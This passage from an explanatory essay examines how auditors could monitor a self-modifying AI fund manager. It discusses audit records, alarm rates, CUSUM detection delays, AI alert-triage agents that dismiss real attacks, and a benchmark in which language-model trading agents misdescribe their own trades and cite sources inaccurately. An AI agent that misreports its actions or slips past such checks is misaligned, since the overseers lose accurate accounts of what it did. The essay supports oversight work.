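That schedule would not suit a manager that alters itself. If the example fund's manager could revise its own code after every reallocation, there could be 1,440 releases a day. Even a daily comparison might miss a temporary change. Suppose someone raises the limit on a single order at 9:00 and restores it at 9:05. The evening comparison would show the correct limit, although five decisions had been made under the wrong one. The auditor would need the log of changes as well as the settings.

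### How common is continuous auditing?

Half of the firms that responded to a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey used some sort of continuous auditing technique, and most of the rest planned to do so soon, according to *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018). That figure probably overstates how many auditors were testing transactions as they happened, even for 2006. The IIA's 2025 guide gives no newer figure.

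"Some sort of technique" can cover very different activities. Slides by the American consultancy Visual Risk IQ (2008) list companies that had adopted continuous auditing or continuous control monitoring. Pfizer monitored transactions, while Honeywell and T-Mobile checked software configurations and whether one person held powers that should be separate. The bank Wells Fargo frequently reassessed its risks to decide which audits to carry out. All of these could count as a "yes" in a survey, although deciding which audits to carry out does not test a payment on the day someone makes it.

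Definitions also differ on timing. The 1999 Canadian and American definition requires written reports at the time of the events or shortly afterwards. KPMG's definition, given in Compact's *Continuous auditing continuous monitoring (CA/CM)*, requires only that audit data be collected "on a frequent or continuous basis". A department that runs a script every month could meet KPMG's definition but not the older one. The IIA has also broadened its guidance. Its first guide focused on monitoring transactions, according to the 2015 second edition of *Continuous Auditing*. The current edition also covers control settings, security incidents and the risk assessments that auditors use for planning.

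Some firms may also have counted monitoring by their managers as continuous auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, made managers of American listed companies assess their financial controls every year, and Treasury & Risk describes a "mammoth installation" of monitoring systems as a result. A firm whose finance department ran such a system might well have told a surveyor that it did continuous auditing. In *Should internal audit perform continuous auditing?*, Marks (2012) relays a finding from a company that ran another survey, in Germany, where most heads of internal audit thought that internal audit should not use these techniques because monitoring controls was management's job.

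A fund's statement that it has continuous auditing is not very informative by itself. Its owners would learn more by asking which records the tests cover and how often the tests run.

### The records behind one reallocation

Suppose the example fund's manager sells $200 million of American government bonds at 10:42 on a Tuesday morning and uses the money to buy British shares. To examine that decision properly, an auditor needs eight records, covering what the manager was allowed to do, what it knew, what it ordered and what the fund ended up owning.

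| Record | Where it comes from | What the auditor can obtain independently |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate version in force | The board issues it, and the manager loads a copy | The official text, from the board |
| Model version | The manager's log | The AI provider's usage log, if the fund rents the model |
| Instructions, including prompts and code | The manager's files | Usually nothing, unless someone outside the investment team keeps copies |
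| Data consulted | The manager's log | What the data vendors published by 10:42, but not what the manager read |
| Order | The manager's order system | The broker's record of what it received |
| Execution: price, quantity and time | The broker or exchange | The same record, sent directly to the auditor |
| Resulting position | The fund's ledger | A recalculation from the opening position and the broker's records |
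| Custodian's confirmation | The custodian, the bank that holds the fund's securities | The confirmation itself, sent directly to the auditor |

Independent evidence is strong from the order onwards, because the broker and custodian have their own reasons to keep accurate records and the manager can't edit those records. Evidence of what happened before the order comes mainly from the manager itself. An auditor can therefore prove that the fund bought the shares, and at what price, but may have no outside evidence of why.

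An auditor can use fingerprints to check whether the mandate, the model or the instructions have changed. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file, and any alteration to the file changes the code. If the board keeps the fingerprint of the mandate it approved, the auditor can compare it with the fingerprint of the copy the manager loaded. The same method can show that the model's files are identical to those the fund tested in March. If a language model's files have changed, though, the auditor can't read the effect from them, as they could if a payment limit had gone from $50,000 to $500,000. The record may show only that version 7 replaced version 6.

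An auditor who collected only orders and executions would lack the context to interpret them. Vasarhelyi's slides describe a project at the insurer MetLife in which the team had records of more than 200,000 wire transfers, but the records contained little information and the team knew little about the systems that fed them. An auditor with a complete list of a fund's trades could have the same problem. A purchase of British shares might be a sensible response to a fall in their price, or it might result from a data feed that misplaced a decimal point. The auditor could tell which only by examining the data that the manager consulted.

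An embedded module is the best way to get this information. It could copy the instructions, the data and the model's output at the moment of each decision, including any stated reasons. Those reasons are evidence of what the model wrote, which may differ from what produced the trade. The module should sit in the program that passes orders to brokers, where no agent that can rewrite code can access it. If that program refuses orders without complete records, an agent can't trade without supplying them. This refusal is a pre-trade control, so management would have to be responsible for it.

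A separate layer would collect the outside records and compare them with the module's. Bell Laboratories' method of following quantities from step to step works well here. If the manager makes 1,440 decisions in a day and logs three orders for each, the brokers should have received 4,320 orders. If they received 4,330, ten orders have no recorded decision. For each holding, the opening quantity plus purchases minus sales should equal the closing quantity, apart from events such as share splits. This test is stricter than any in the telephone example because it needs no averages.

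The auditor would also need market prices from a vendor that the manager doesn't control. The overpayments in the example fund would pass all of the matching tests, because every record would show the same wrong price. To detect the overpayment, the auditor has to know what the shares cost elsewhere in the market at 10:42, and the clocks of the manager, the broker and the vendor have to be synchronized closely enough for a fair comparison.

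Settings are the third thing to watch. In the system Ang and colleagues describe, the auditor would compare the list of permitted asset classes and the 6% cap on tracking error with the policy statement the board approved. The auditor should also check the threshold above which a person must approve changes to the agents' code. If someone doubled that threshold, larger changes would take effect without approval, and tests of individual trades would not detect it.

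These records arrive at different times. The module's copy is available within seconds, and the broker's report soon after the trade. The custodian can confirm that the fund owns British shares only once they settle, normally two business days after the trade, and by then the manager has made at least 2,880 more decisions. An auditor who reports within the minute therefore relies largely on what the manager has recorded about itself, and gets stronger evidence later.

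Some decisions never produce an outside record. If the manager considers selling the bonds at 10:42 and decides to keep them, no broker receives an order and the custodian has nothing new to confirm. The only record of that choice is the manager's own, even though holding on to a bad investment can cost as much as buying one.

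## How tests raise alarms and how quickly they detect a fault

An auditor who receives records every minute can't read them all, so software has to pick out the ones worth investigating. A fixed rule flags an exception, a transaction that breaks the rule, such as a purchase in a country the mandate prohibits. A statistical model flags an anomaly, a value that breaks no rule but is far from the model's prediction, such as three times the usual volume of bond sales on a quiet day. Either can be a false alarm, meaning that investigation finds no fault.

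### Rules first, then statistics

Kogan, Alles, Vasarhelyi and Wu combined the two kinds of test in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System* (2014). They simulated an audit of a large health care company's purchasing, using nine months of data from ten facilities, with roughly 330,000 to 550,000 records for each activity.

The first stage checked individual records against fixed rules, which might require, for example, that every payment have a matching order. The second stage checked daily totals, which vary less than single orders. The totals for different activities are linked because goods ordered this week are delivered and paid for a little later. Kogan and colleagues compared several ways of modelling those links, including ordinary regression and vector autoregression, which predicts each day's totals from earlier totals for all the activities. If the actual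 total fell outside the predicted range, the model raised an alarm.

To measure how well the models detected errors, the researchers seeded the data with errors and counted how many the models missed and how many ordinary days they flagged. They also simulated an auditor who investigates each day's alarms and corrects any error before the next day's test. The models detected errors better with these corrections.

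An uncorrected error can hide later ones by widening the range a model treats as normal. Suppose a hospital orders about 2,000 items a day, with a standard deviation of 150, and the model flags any day more than two standard deviations from the average of the last 20. The normal range is then 1,700 to 2,300. If a clerk's uncorrected mistake turns one day's total into 8,000, the average rises to 2,300 and the standard deviation to about 1,300. For the next 20 days, the model would accept any total up to about 4,900, so it would miss a day on which the hospital ordered everything twice, or about 4,000 items.

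The gain therefore depends on somebody investigating every day. An investment fund also gets only part of it, because an auditor can correct a wrong record overnight but can't undo a bad purchase by correcting its entry.

Seeded errors are convenient for testing because the researcher knows where they all are, but they include only the kinds of error the researcher thought of. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) notes that studies of accounting anomalies typically use one organisation's data and inject only a few kinds of error. The procurement simulation also used a single company. Its results are good evidence that daily correction helps, but weaker evidence of how many real faults the same models would find elsewhere.

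### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an auditor tests one million transactions, of which 100 are faulty. The test catches 95% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the 10,094 alarms are real. One person spending ten minutes on each alarm would take about 210 working days to check them all.

A more sensitive test that caught all 100 faults would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate raises this share far more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the auditor gets about 1,095 alarms, 8.7% of them real, and at 0.01%, about 195, nearly half of them real.

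One way to reduce false alarms is to run a second test on everything the first one flags. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 190 alarms remain, of which 90 are real. But two tests that read the same faulty price feed will make the same mistakes, so the second will remove very few false alarms.

The example fund makes only 1,440 decisions a day, so one test with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 14 false alarms a day, which is manageable. But an auditor would probably want many tests, covering prices, limits, counterparties, data feeds and so on. Fifty independent tests at that rate would produce 720 false alarms a day, and about 40% of decisions would set off at least one. The problem would be worse in a market crash, because almost every value would look unusual at once, just when the auditors were busiest.

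A test whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth its cost. Suppose investigating an alarm costs $500 and each fault costs $69,000, the average overpayment per decision in the example fund. Investigating all 10,094 alarms would cost about $5.0 million and prevent $6.6 million of losses, if every fault the auditor found could still be corrected. The fund would save money, provided it could find enough staff and they stayed attentive after a hundred false alarms in a row.

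### Ranking the alarms

Auditors who can't investigate every alarm can start with those most likely to be real. In *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) tried this on the register of Sweden's state pension agency, which handles the occupational pensions of more than 1.1 million current and former government employees.

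They looked for errors in employment dates. An employer may forget to report a departure or report one that never happened, and either mistake can affect a pension. The data covered 131,039 people, with more than 130 indicators for each, such as type of contract, salary and reasons for absence. The agency's internal audit expert had labelled the records of 6,538 people, about 5%, as errors because somebody had later corrected the date.

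Svanberg and colleagues used XGBoost, a machine learning program that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the ones before. They trained it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this with each tenth until it had scored every entry. The score is the estimated probability that the entry is wrong. An auditor chooses a threshold and investigates every entry that scores above it.

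| Threshold | Errors found | Share of all labelled errors | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,177 | 18% | 435 | 73% |
| 0.3 | about 1,900 | 29% | about 1,700 | 53% |
| 0.2 | about 3,300 | 51% | about 5,900 | 36% |
| 0.1 | about 4,600 | 70% | about 13,000 | 26% |

Each step down the table adds more false alarms per extra error found than the step before. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds fewer than two false alarms for each extra error found, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds nearly six. Svanberg and colleagues point out that the best threshold is where the cost of investigating one more alarm equals the value of finding the error, but they did not have those costs for the pension agency.

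With fixed rules, the auditor cannot set the number of alarms in advance. If a rule flags every payment above $50,000 and produces 10,000 alarms, the auditor can raise the limit to $75,000 but will not know how many alarms remain until the system runs again. Svanberg and colleagues still recommend rules where there are fewer than about 500 alarms, or where regulations require explicit criteria.

Ranking flagged payments can help even when real errors are very rare. Svanberg and colleagues describe a study by Rozario and Issa of duplicate payments in an American county, where only 7 of 6,980 flagged payments were true duplicates. Auditors working in random order would have checked about 1,000 payments for each duplicate they found. Ranking put four of the seven in the top 800, or one in 200, but the other three were among the remaining 6,000 or so, which auditors probably would not have reached.

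The Swedish result has two limits. The labels include only errors that somebody had already found, so some "false alarms" may have been real errors no one had noticed. Svanberg and colleagues also treated the register as a fixed file and didn't test whether the scores would stay accurate as new data came in.

They advise using the method with at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and advise against it when the rate is below 0.5% or business processes change rapidly. The error rate in the base-rate example is 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the 0.5% minimum. The method would probably also be unsuitable for an automated manager that rewrites its own code, because the errors made by version 6 may be a poor guide to those made by version 7.

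### Ignored alarms

Excessive alarms are a long-standing concern in continuous auditing. Best, Singh and Halliday (2023), in *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*, recall that Siemens's American IT audit department worried that auditors would ignore alarms or switch them off, especially in the early stages of a new system. The six experienced assurance professionals they interviewed in Australia also regarded floods of alarms as a main barrier to continuous monitoring. The interviews describe how alarms become a barrier, but six are too few to establish how often this happens.

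One interviewee described a case in which most of the alarms were correct. Staff were breaking the organisation's policies so often that the software raised a huge number of alarms, and people switched them off. Too many alarms can therefore hide a widespread fault better than no alarms would, because everyone assumes the test is broken.

Another suggestion from the interviews was to wait before raising an alarm, for example until exceptions have continued for more than three months. That might be sensible for a control over staff training, but at the example fund a three-month wait would cost about $9 billion.

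Auditors could also investigate a random sample of the alarms. Jans and Hosseinpour (2018), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, object that this undermines the main strength of testing every transaction. In the base-rate example, an auditor who investigated 500 of the 10,094 alarms at random would expect to find about five of the 100 faults. Jans and Hosseinpour propose a classifier that can label a transaction "uncertain" as well as acceptable or not acceptable. The auditor judges the uncertain cases, and the classifier learns from those judgements. This uses the auditor's time well, but the auditor never sees the mistakes that the classifier is confident about.

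### Can AI investigate the alarms?

Another response is to add investigators, which could be AI systems. The evidence from banking and computer security is mixed, and results depend heavily on how the system is built.

Banks have a similar problem detecting money laundering. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a baseline of fixed rules caught 78% of the suspicious cases, but only 18% of its alarms were real. A language model that didn't look up further evidence caught 60%, and 31% of its alarms were real, but it still performed worse overall than older machine learning methods. A system that retrieved evidence and checked its reasoning against that evidence performed best.

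*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system that a team of three full-time analysts used in live work for a month to look for money mules, people who pass criminal money through their accounts. The system combined machine learning with explanations written by a language model. The share of alerts that proved worth investigating rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, so the analysts wasted about 11 investigations in every 100 instead of 39. This share doesn't measure how many mules the system missed, and a system can raise it by flagging only the obvious cases.

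In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that the main problem with language-model agents was that they missed attacks. The agents received 1,247 security alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from attacks. They could search the network's logs before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or pass it to a person. The researchers tried five common agent designs, and each dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

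The agents' logs showed two causes. When a search found nothing, the agents often took that as evidence that nothing was wrong, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision also led to more errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system with three agents. One proposes a decision, a second challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third judges between them and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people. That is a large improvement, but the test set was fairly easy. Two kinds of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attacks and none of the harmless activity, so a simple rule that escalated only those two kinds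 would have missed just 2.2% of the attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the alerts, whereas real faults make up less than 1% in the base-rate example.

For a fund, keeping the second agent separate is the most useful part of the design, because an AI investigator that starts by reading the manager's own explanation of a trade may well accept it, as the self-reviewing agents did.

### Adding up small signs

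All the tests so far apply to one transaction or one day at a time. They work badly for the example fund's fault, because a $69,000 overpayment on a single trade looks ordinary and only the accumulated total is unusual.

Statisticians call the problem of detecting such a change as early as possible "quickest change detection". Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's early method raised an alarm the first time a measurement fell outside set limits. Because it ignored all previous measurements, it was slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page later proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence.

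Suppose the auditor compares the price of every trade with the market price at that moment. Without any fault, the differences average zero and have a standard deviation of $690,000. The fault moves the average by $69,000, which is a shift of *d* = 0.1 standard deviations. If *x* is the overpayment on the latest trade, measured in standard deviations, the auditor updates the total *W* as follows:

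new *W* = the larger of 0 and (old *W* + *d* × *x* − *d*²/2).

Before the fault, the added term averages −*d*²/2, or −0.005, so the total keeps drifting back to zero. After the fault it averages +0.005, and the total climbs. The auditor investigates when it passes a chosen level. A level of ln(*A*) guarantees an average of at least *A* observations between false alarms, and since the total climbs by *d*²/2 per observation,

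delay ≈ ln(*A*) / (*d*²/2).

With *d* = 0.1 and *A* = 100,000, the delay is 11.5 / 0.005, or about 2,300 observations. At one independent observation a minute, that is 1.6 days, during which the fund loses about $160 million. Shewhart's method, set to the same rate of false alarms, would take about 64,000 observations, or 45 days, and the fund would lose about $4.5 billion.

Detection time depends heavily on the size of the fault because the formula squares *d*. A shift of one standard deviation would take about 23 observations to detect. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) makes the same point about markets, where small changes take much longer to detect than large ones.

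Reducing false alarms adds less delay here than in the earlier examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of *A*. Making them ten times rarer adds only about 460 observations, or under eight hours, to the time needed to detect a fault. An auditor who ran 100 separate CUSUMs, one for each market or broker, could keep the overall rate of false alarms unchanged by making them 100 times rarer in each CUSUM, which would lengthen the delay by 40%.

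Now suppose the auditor sees only the fund's daily returns compared with its benchmark. The illustrative portfolio built by Ang and colleagues had a tracking error of 2.41% a year, or about 0.15% per trading day. The fault costs 3.65% a year, or about 0.0145% per trading day, so *d* is again close to 0.1. The CUSUM still needs about 2,300 observations, but collecting them at one per trading day takes about nine years, during which the fund would lose more than $330 billion.

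That comparison is somewhat unfair to the daily test. A false alarm every 100,000 observations means one every 69 days for the minute-by-minute test and one every 400 years or so for the daily one. The simple formula also overstates the delay, because a level of ln(*A*) produces fewer false alarms than the auditor asked for. For small shifts and an alarm level *b*, a closer approximation is

*A* ≈ (2/*d*²)(e^*b* − *b* − 1), delay ≈ (2/*d*²)(*b* + e^(−*b*) − 1).

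This reduces the delay for *A* = 100,000 from 2,300 observations to about 1,050. If the auditor accepts one false alarm every ten years from either test, the delays are about 1.3 days for trade prices and 1.5 years for daily returns.

Philips, Yashchin and Stein (2003) applied the CUSUM to human fund managers. According to the abstract published by IBM Research, the CUSUM can detect within 40 months that a manager is merely matching the benchmark, and can detect underperformance sooner, whereas people often claim that it takes 40 years to determine whether a manager beats the benchmark. A 40-month delay would still cost the example fund about $120 billion.

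### When observations are not independent

The formula assumes that observations are independent, but an automated manager's trades often aren't. The manager may split one large order into 30 small ones, or act on the same forecast all morning, so if the market moves against it at 10:42, it will probably look as if it overpaid at 10:43 as well.

This causes two problems. The first is extra false alarms, because a run of bad prices with a single cause looks like a lasting shift. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites many studies in which charts designed for independent data gave seriously misleading results on correlated data.

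An auditor can deal with this by modelling the correlation. In the model Polunchenko and Raghavan use, each observation equals a fraction λ of the previous one, plus a constant and fresh noise. The auditor subtracts the predictable part and runs the CUSUM on the remainder, which is independent. But subtracting the predictable part also removes most of a lasting shift, which leads to the second problem. If the average moves by *d* standard deviations, the information in each observation falls from *d*²/2 to

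(*d*²/2) × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.9, this is one nineteenth of the original. The delay grows from 1.6 days to about 30, and the loss from $160 million to about $3 billion.

Sampling the same process more often barely helps. If the auditor measures it every six seconds instead of every minute, there are ten times as many observations, but the correlation between neighbouring ones rises from 0.9 to about 0.99 (0.9 to the power of one tenth). The total information per minute therefore rises by only about 0.1%. To detect a fault sooner, the auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a second price source or trades in unrelated markets.

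The formula also assumes that the auditor knows the size of the shift in advance. If the auditor designs the test for *d* = 0.1 and the true shift is 0.05, the average change in the total is 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.005, which is zero. The total then fluctuates without trending upward, and takes roughly nine days to reach the alarm level even with independent observations. Halme and Koivunen describe methods for unknown shifts, which estimate the size from recent data or run several tests in parallel. These methods add some delay or computing, and the auditor still has to know what normal data look like, which is difficult when both the markets and the manager keep changing.

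### From the alarm to the report

An alarm means only that a number is above a threshold. The reporting delay *D* continues until somebody finds the cause and reports the fault, so it includes both the wait for an investigator and the investigation itself.

Suppose the fund's tests raise 100 alarms a day and the staff can clear 80. After 90 days there are 1,800 alarms in the queue, and the staff take more than 22 days to reach a new one. If that alarm is the one about the overpayments, the delay costs about $2.25 billion. Having a quarter more staff from the start would have prevented the queue.

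Running the tests once a night instead of once a minute adds half a day to detection on average, or $50 million. More frequent testing is therefore probably worth its cost, but it saves far less than independent evidence (which would save about 29 days in the correlated example) or having enough investigators to keep the queue short. Ranking the queue could bring the right alarm forward if the new fault resembles past errors closely enough to get a high score.

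## What an auditor can judge at once and what takes years

If a fund buys British shares at 10:42, an auditor can tell within days whether it overpaid, because the market price at that time is known. Whether the purchase was wise depends on what the shares earn over the following years, so testing more often won't reveal that any sooner.

### Four levels of audit evidence

*Principles of Analytic Monitoring for Continuous Assurance* (Vasarhelyi, Alles and Kogan, 2004) divides an auditor's work into four levels: transactions, compliance with measurement rules, estimates, and high-level judgments. Software can do most of the transaction checking. At higher levels, the auditor's conclusions depend more on opinion and future events.

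| Level | A test on the example fund | Evidence | Earliest reliable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Did the $200 million bond sale happen as logged, and did it keep the fund within its limits? | The mandate, and the broker's and custodian's records | At once for the limit, two business days for settlement |
| Measurement rules | Does the ledger value each listed share at the closing price and the day's exchange rate? | Outside prices and exchange rates, and the fund's accounting policy | The same evening |
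| Estimates | Is an office building worth the $2 billion shown in the ledger? | Leases and sales of similar buildings, and eventually the fund's own sale | Partly at once, fully only after a sale |
| High-level judgments | Was it wise to move money from bonds into shares? | The manager's records from that day, and later returns | The same day for the reasoning, years for the result |

A breached limit is the quickest problem to find, because the test is simple arithmetic. If the mandate caps government bonds at 30% of the fund and a purchase takes them to 30.1%, software can flag it within a second. But the result can be wrong if the valuations are wrong. Suppose the mandate caps unlisted assets at 5%, and the ledger shows $48 billion of them in a $1 trillion fund. If they are really worth $53 billion, they make up about 5.3% of the fund and exceed the limit, but the fund will keep passing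 the test until somebody revalues them.

Measurement rules determine the value a fund records for each holding. An auditor who recalculated every listed holding each evening would catch a ledger that still showed a share at its purchase price. Some rules, however, require judgement. Funds normally use the market price for a security that trades actively and a model for one that doesn't, so someone has to decide whether a bond that last traded three weeks ago still has a market price.

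Estimates take longer to judge. Suppose the office building earns $100 million a year in rent after costs. It is worth $2 billion if buyers expect a yield of 5%, but about $1.82 billion if they expect 5.5%. The auditor can check today that the rent agrees with the leases and that similar buildings recently sold at yields near 5%. But two honest valuers could easily differ by half a percentage point, which changes the value by about $180 million. The best evidence is an actual sale, but that may be ten years away and would show only what the building was worth on the day it sold.

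With enough sales, the auditor can test the estimates as a group. Suppose individual sale prices differ from the latest valuations with a standard deviation of 10%, and the fund's last 20 sales averaged 6% below valuation. The standard error of that average is 10% / √20, or 2.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A fund that sells five buildings a year would take four years to make 20 sales. The sample might still be unrepresentative, because the fund chooses which buildings to sell.

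High-level judgments include how much risk to take, how to divide the fund between shares and bonds, and whether to keep using the automated manager. An auditor can assess them by their results or by the reasoning behind them.

### How long it takes to detect skill

Investors often measure a manager's skill by the information ratio, *R*. This is the average yearly return above the benchmark, divided by the volatility of that excess return. If the excess returns of different years are independent, their average over *Y* years has a standard error equal to the volatility divided by √*Y*. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which shows how far the record is from what luck alone would tend to produce:

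*t* ≈ *R*√*Y*, so *Y* ≈ (*t*/*R*)².

A common standard of proof is a *t* of 2, which a manager with no skill would exceed about one time in 40. An exceptional manager with an *R* of 1 takes four years to reach it. A manager with an *R* of 0.5, a good long-run record, takes 16 years, and a modestly skilled one with an *R* of 0.25 takes 64.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a skilled manager can have bad luck. After 16 years, a manager whose true *R* is 0.5 has only an even chance of showing a *t* above 2. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 32 years of returns.

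Suppose the example fund has a tracking error of 2.41% a year, the same as the illustrative portfolio that Ang and colleagues built. A manager that beat the benchmark by 1% a year would add $10 billion a year, but with an *R* of 0.41, it would need about 23 years to prove its skill.

A manager that rewrites its own code may never build a long enough record. Sixteen years of returns from versions 1 to 40 are weak evidence about version 41. The meta agent in the design by Ang and colleagues has only three years of returns to judge from, which at an *R* of 0.5 would give a *t* of about 0.9. Unless it has better evidence than returns, some of its rewrites will respond to luck.

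### Why looking more often doesn't help

Suppose the auditor divides each year into *n* periods. The average excess return per period is 1/*n* of the yearly figure, while the volatility per period is 1/√*n* of the yearly figure. The ratio of the two falls from *R* to *R*/√*n*. There are now *nY* observations, so

*t* ≈ (*R*/√*n*) × √(*nY*) = *R*√*Y*.

The *n* cancels out, so hourly figures give the same *t* as yearly ones. This is because a fund's average growth depends only on its starting and final values. If it grew from $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion, checking its value 8,760 times in between doesn't change the average.

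Frequent return figures do help an auditor measure volatility. The standard error of a volatility estimate from *N* independent returns is roughly 1/√(2*N*) of the true value, or about 9% after 63 trading days. If the manager's true tracking error is 6%, three months of daily returns will usually put the estimate between 5% and 7%. An auditor can therefore tell within a few months whether the manager is taking far too much risk, though it takes years to tell whether the risk is increasing returns.

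More observations also help if they come from more independent decisions. Suppose a manager makes *N* independent bets a year, each with an expected gain equal to *q* times its volatility. The total expected gain grows in proportion to *N*, but the effect of luck grows only in proportion to √*N*, so *R* = *q*√*N* and *t* = *q*√(*NY*). If all 526,000 of the example manager's yearly decisions were independent and *q* were 0.01, *t* would reach 2 after 40,000 decisions, or 28 days.

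But if all those decisions followed from one market forecast a month, the manager would in effect be making 12 bets a year. Even with a *q* of 0.1, ten times higher, *t* would reach 2 only after 400 bets, or 33 years.

A very small correlation can cause most of this damage. If any two decisions in the same year have a correlation of ρ, the *N* decisions contain only as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

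independent ones. With a correlation of 0.001, the 526,000 decisions are worth about 1,000, and the 28 days become about 40 years. An auditor who wants to judge skill from returns therefore needs to know how many separate forecasts lie behind the trades. The choice of broker and the timing of orders may give thousands of fairly independent tests a month. A decision to hold more shares than bonds gives very few, and for most funds it matters much more.

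### Auditing the reasoning behind a trade

An auditor can examine how the manager reached each decision instead of waiting for returns. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried this on 13 language models acting as trading agents. Each agent had a simulated account of 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and could trade ten Shanghai-listed technology stocks at real prices. The agents each made three decisions a day on 82 trading days from March to June 2026, for a total of 246 decisions per agent and 3,198 in all.

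An agent's report, its order and the change in its account can differ from one another, so Liu and colleagues first used the account records to establish what each agent had bought or sold, then applied eight checks.

| Check | What a pass requires | Trading windows with a gap, lowest to highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Report present | The agent filed a valid report | 0–13% |
| Report matches account | The trade it described is the one that took place | 0–25% |
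| Order matches account | The quantity it ordered is the quantity that changed hands | 0–23% |
| Response matches account | The system's confirmation agrees with the new position | 0–18% |
| Sources | The cited material is real, accurately described and consistent with the trade | 14–57% |
| Key facts | The report deals with the important facts available at the time | 39–63% |
| Account statements | Claims about holdings, costs, profits and cash agree with the ledger | 0–49% |
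| Continuity | The agent explains why its view changed since its last trade in the same share | 0–23% |

Software handled the first four checks. For the others, two of the researchers labelled 1,384 trades independently, agreed on about 96% of the labels, and settled their disagreements with two outside specialists. A small minority of the "gaps" are cases where the records were too poor to decide.

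The key-facts check comes closest to auditing a judgment on the day it is made. Using only material available at the time, and without seeing the agent's report or trade, the researchers listed the important facts about a share. They fixed this list before comparing it with the report. An agent could fail by citing a company's revenue growth as a reason to buy while ignoring a large loss in the same document. If it discussed the loss, it could still buy the share and pass, so the check doesn't require it to agree with the auditor's opinion of the investment.

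At least one check found a gap in 781 (73%) of the 1,070 windows with labelled trades. Problems with evidence were the most common, at 67%. The agent running on Qwen3 235B filed a valid report in every trading window, but misdescribed its own trades in a quarter of them.

Returns were a poor guide to these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.8%, and had gaps in 68% of its trading windows. GPT-5.2 had the fewest gaps, at 52%, but lost 1.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most, at 91%, and gained 6.0%. Across the 12 agents that traded, the correlation between return and gap rate works out to about +0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few agents.

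The period was also far too short to identify a skilled agent. The best annual Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility, with no benchmark subtracted) was 2.23. Over 82 trading days, about a third of a year, this gives a *t*-statistic of only 1.3. If 12 agents with an expected return of zero traded independently, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 70%.

### Do the flagged trades lose money?

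Liu and colleagues replayed the trading period without the trades that had evidence gaps, and the average return of the 12 agents rose from 3.95% to 12.81%. When they instead deleted equal numbers of purchases and sales at random, the average return also rose, by about 5.3 percentage points. The extra gain from removing the flagged trades was within the range that random deletion could produce, so the higher return is weak evidence that poorly supported trades were bad trades. The improvement in the Sharpe ratio, however, was outside that range.

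Most of the deleted trades were sales (563 out of 849), so the agents in the replay kept more of their shares, which may explain much of the improvement. The effect also varied widely between agents. Without its flagged trades, Claude Opus 4.5's return fell from 10.8% to 2.0%, while that of GPT-6 Sol, which the researchers tested later, rose from 4.9% to 38.3%. When they removed only GPT-6 Sol's confirmed failures, its return rose by 24 percentage points, and a single stock contributed more than all of that gain.

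The gaps therefore show that an agent's reasoning was incomplete, but it isn't clear whether they predict losses. They are useful to a state audit office, which must check whether a public fund can justify its decisions as well as whether it made money.

A process audit can also produce a result quickly. If the example fund's manager has gaps in 70% of its decisions and the decisions are independent, one day's 1,440 decisions would measure that rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Labeling that many decisions a day by hand would take a large staff, so the auditor would probably need AI to do it. GPT-6 Pro agreed with the final human labels on 89% of the source checks and 98% of the key-facts checks. An 11% disagreement rate on sources would mean about 158 disputed decisions a day. The key-facts score somewhat overstates what the model can do alone, because people had already compiled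 the lists of facts, arguably the hardest part of the work.

Newer models may have fewer faults that are easy for an auditor to find. GPT-6 Sol had no gaps in execution or in its account statements, but 43% of its trading windows still had evidence gaps.

### What a simulated market can't show

Every order that passed the simulator's rules went through immediately, in full, at the current price. In a real market, a large buy order has to wait for sellers and pushes up the price as it fills. This effect is negligible for a $140,000 account, but if the $1 trillion example fund tried to buy $5 billion of one company's shares in a morning, it might pay several percent more than the price that had made them look attractive. The gains remained when Liu and colleagues repeated the replay with an extra trading cost of 0.2%, but a fixed percentage is a poor substitute for one that rises with the size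 of the order.

A simulation with fixed prices also can't show how other traders would react to the fund. For example, they might notice that it buys after every interest-rate announcement and buy before it does. The same simulation can't show how ten large funds running the same model would affect one another if they all sold at once.

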